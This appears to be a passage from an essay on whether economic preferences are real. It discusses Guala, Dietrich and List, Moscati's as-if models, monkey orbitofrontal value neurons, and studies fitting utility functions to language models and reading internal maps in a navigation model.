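In his later paper, Guala rejects both the behavioural and the mental view. He argues that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that its causes may vary. He compares it to the fragility of a vase. Someone who knows that a vase is fragile can predict that it will break if she drops it, even if she knows nothing about its molecules. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time somebody offers him one, he feels sick and refuses. The time after that, he feels fine but remembers what happened and decides against it. Eventually he avoids pepperoni without thinking. Three different processes led to his refusals, but "Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza" covers them all.

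The causes needn't even be in one head. Guala compares a shopper choosing a car with a committee choosing whom to hire. The shopper takes whichever of two cars is better on more features, while the committee votes on two candidates at a time. If we call the options A, B and C in each case, the rankings could be:

| Shopper | Committee | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | First member | A, B, C |
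| Speed | Second member | C, A, B |
| Price | Third member | B, C, A |

A committee of three votes for A over B by two to one, and also for B over C and C over A. A shopper comparing the features of three products can have preferences that go in the same circle, and someone who looked only at the choices couldn't tell her from the committee. But the shopper is using a short cut to save mental effort and might escape the circle if somebody helped her weigh the features against each other, whereas the committee needs a new voting rule. Guala concludes that economists can predict choices from preferences without knowing what produces those preferences, but that knowing more about the causes usually improves the predictions.

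Dietrich and List could accept most of this. They too define a preference by its role, as whatever directs an agent's actions, and they agree with Dennett that descriptions of neurons cannot replace talk of beliefs and wants. They suggest that Gul and Pesendorfer mistakenly think their case for "brainless" economics is a case for mindless economics.

The disagreement with Guala is partly over the word "mental". He thinks that if any state with the right role counts as mental, mentalism becomes too easy to accept and no longer captures what economists are arguing about. Economists want to know how much the study of human psychology can improve their models. It can probably improve a model of the shopper a great deal, and a model of the committee much less.

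### Should we believe in what our best theories mention?

Dietrich and List also give a general argument that preferences are real:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we accept that the things our best theories refer to exist, unless we have a special reason to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Physicists accept quarks on these grounds, although nobody has ever seen one. If economists accept the three premises, they should accept preferences too.

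Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, doubts that there is a best theory to consult. Expected utility theory can be stated in terms of a ranking of gambles, while other respectable theories describe people as following simple rules without one. If we took all these theories literally, we would have to believe that the ranking both does and doesn't exist. This is a good reason not to read any particular theory too literally, but a weaker reason to doubt that people have preferences at all, because even the simple rules assume that people prefer more money to less.

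Moscati's main target is the claim that newer theories describe how people really think. Behavioural economists often say that expected utility is only an as-if model, and that prospect theory is better because it is psychologically realistic. Supporters of simple rules say the same about prospect theory. Moscati thinks all of them are as-if models. One of the simple rules, the priority heuristic, shows why. Suppose someone has to choose between a 10% chance of $120, otherwise nothing, and a 15% chance of $50, otherwise $5. She is supposed to do the following:

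1. Check that neither gamble is worth at least twice as much as the other on average. They are worth $12 and $11.75, so she can use the rule.
2. Compare the worst outcomes, $0 and $5. The difference is less than a tenth of the biggest prize, so she goes on.
3. Compare the chances of those outcomes, 90% and 85%. The difference is less than 10 percentage points, so she goes on.
4. Compare the best outcomes, and choose the gamble with the $120 prize.

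Few people notice themselves doing anything like this. Prospect theory requires harder arithmetic, and Moscati also finds it odd that, taken literally, the theory implies a person might know her chance of winning is 50%, turn it into a weight of 25%, and then decide by the second number although she knows the first is correct. This objection isn't decisive, since someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer.

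A defender of these theories could say that people make the calculations unconsciously, just as they judge distances by comparing the images from their two eyes without noticing. Moscati answers that this is a roundabout way of calling the theory an as-if model, because the only evidence for the hidden calculation is that it predicts people's choices. He is right if choices and introspection are all the evidence there is. Brain recordings could provide another kind, and he accepts that a realistic reading of decision theory may one day be justified.

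### Looking for value in the brain

In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known recordings of this kind. They had two monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices by moving their eyes. If a monkey offered one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B chooses each about equally often, then one drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. The researchers can therefore state the value of every offer in the same unit.

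They recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes. The activity of about half of them varied with the offers. Most of those responses followed one of three things:

- the value of one of the juices on offer
- the value of the juice that the monkey chose
- which of the two juices it chose

A neuron that follows the chosen value would respond about equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, although they differ in taste and amount. The responses didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so the neurons weren't just preparing a movement.

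We would hope to find this if the monkey chose by comparing values, but a quantity can vary with value without affecting the choice. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues therefore passed electric currents through the same area while monkeys were choosing. A weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in the direction the researchers had predicted, as if particular offers had become more valuable. A stronger current disrupted their choices.

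Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021) that the brain doesn't normally choose by putting every option on a single scale of value. Researchers calculate value from an animal's choices and then look for neurons whose activity varies with it, but many other things vary with value too. For example, a monkey may pay more attention to a better offer. It's also possible to choose without calculating values. People often use rules of thumb, and an animal can learn directly what to do in a situation by repeating whatever has worked. A monkey that had learned "take one drop of A unless there are more than three drops of B" would choose as though a drop of A were worth three of B, without having a value for either.

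The experiments with electric currents are the best reply to the worry about attention, because they show that activity in this area affects choices. They don't completely rule out learned rules, because a monkey following the rule would also switch to B if a current made three drops of B seem like four.

Experiments that switch the area off have given mixed results. Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues found that rats without a working lateral orbitofrontal cortex chose normally between foods when the choice was familiar, but not when it was new. That fits the idea that a practised animal no longer has to work out what each option is worth. But when Padoa-Schioppa's group switched off the corresponding area in mice, the mice chose between juices much more erratically.

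If neuroscientists establish that monkeys compare values in this way, they will have found preferences in the territory as a mechanism, at least for juice. Moscati's view would then be wrong about that kind of choice. It wouldn't follow that the monkey has a complete ranking of everything it could do, or even that its brain assigns a fixed number to each drop of juice. Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same increase in value changes their activity less when the range is wider. Establishing this mechanism also wouldn't support Fodor's view that wants are structures in a language of thought, since a neuron's firing rate can track an amount without being part of a language.

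If Hayden and Niv are right, the monkeys still prefer one juice to another. They would give up several drops of B for one of A, and hungry rats would still press less for a food that had begun to disgust them. But the brain would not calculate a separate quantity before it chooses. The hiring committee likewise has no neurons that add up the merits of Smith and Jones, yet there is a fact about which of them it would choose. The absence of such a quantity would refute anyone who thinks that a preference just is one, but it wouldn't refute Guala, who expects the causes to vary, or Hausman, whose rankings could depend on brain processes that contain no common scale.

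### Utility functions for language models

A similar dispute has begun over language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. They found that larger models chose more consistently and that such a function fitted their choices better. They took this as evidence that the models have value systems, which become more coherent as models grow.

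The answers also depend on how the researchers ask. Models often favour an option because of its position, so Mazeika and colleagues put each question in both orders and averaged the results. A model that picks the first option both times then looks indifferent between the outcomes, though it may only be following a rule about position. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences expressed by leading models were unstable when the question format changed. A utility function may summarise the answers to one kind of question but not fit the answers to another, as with the people who priced one bet higher and chose the other. Allowing only two answers can also produce a ranking from a model that would have given none if it were free to decline.

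Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the internal activity of the model they had tested. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its best guess at the goal's position was usually within a couple of squares, even in the largest grids. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if these maps had been accurate. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but relying on an inaccurate internal map.

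The evidence is weaker than the 58% makes it seem. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. The true grid also predicted slightly more of the model's moves overall than the reconstructed maps did (about 87% compared with 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurry map to a single best guess. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but having more positions to choose from also makes it easier to find one that fits.

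They also tried the equivalent of the electric current, altering the model's internal activity as if the goal, or the model itself, were in a different square. Altering one layer at a time, at the points where they had read the maps, didn't change its moves. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model takes in the grid or just before it gives its answer. Stimulating the area where researchers had found values shifted the monkeys' choices, but nobody has yet shown that this model uses the maps researchers can read in it.
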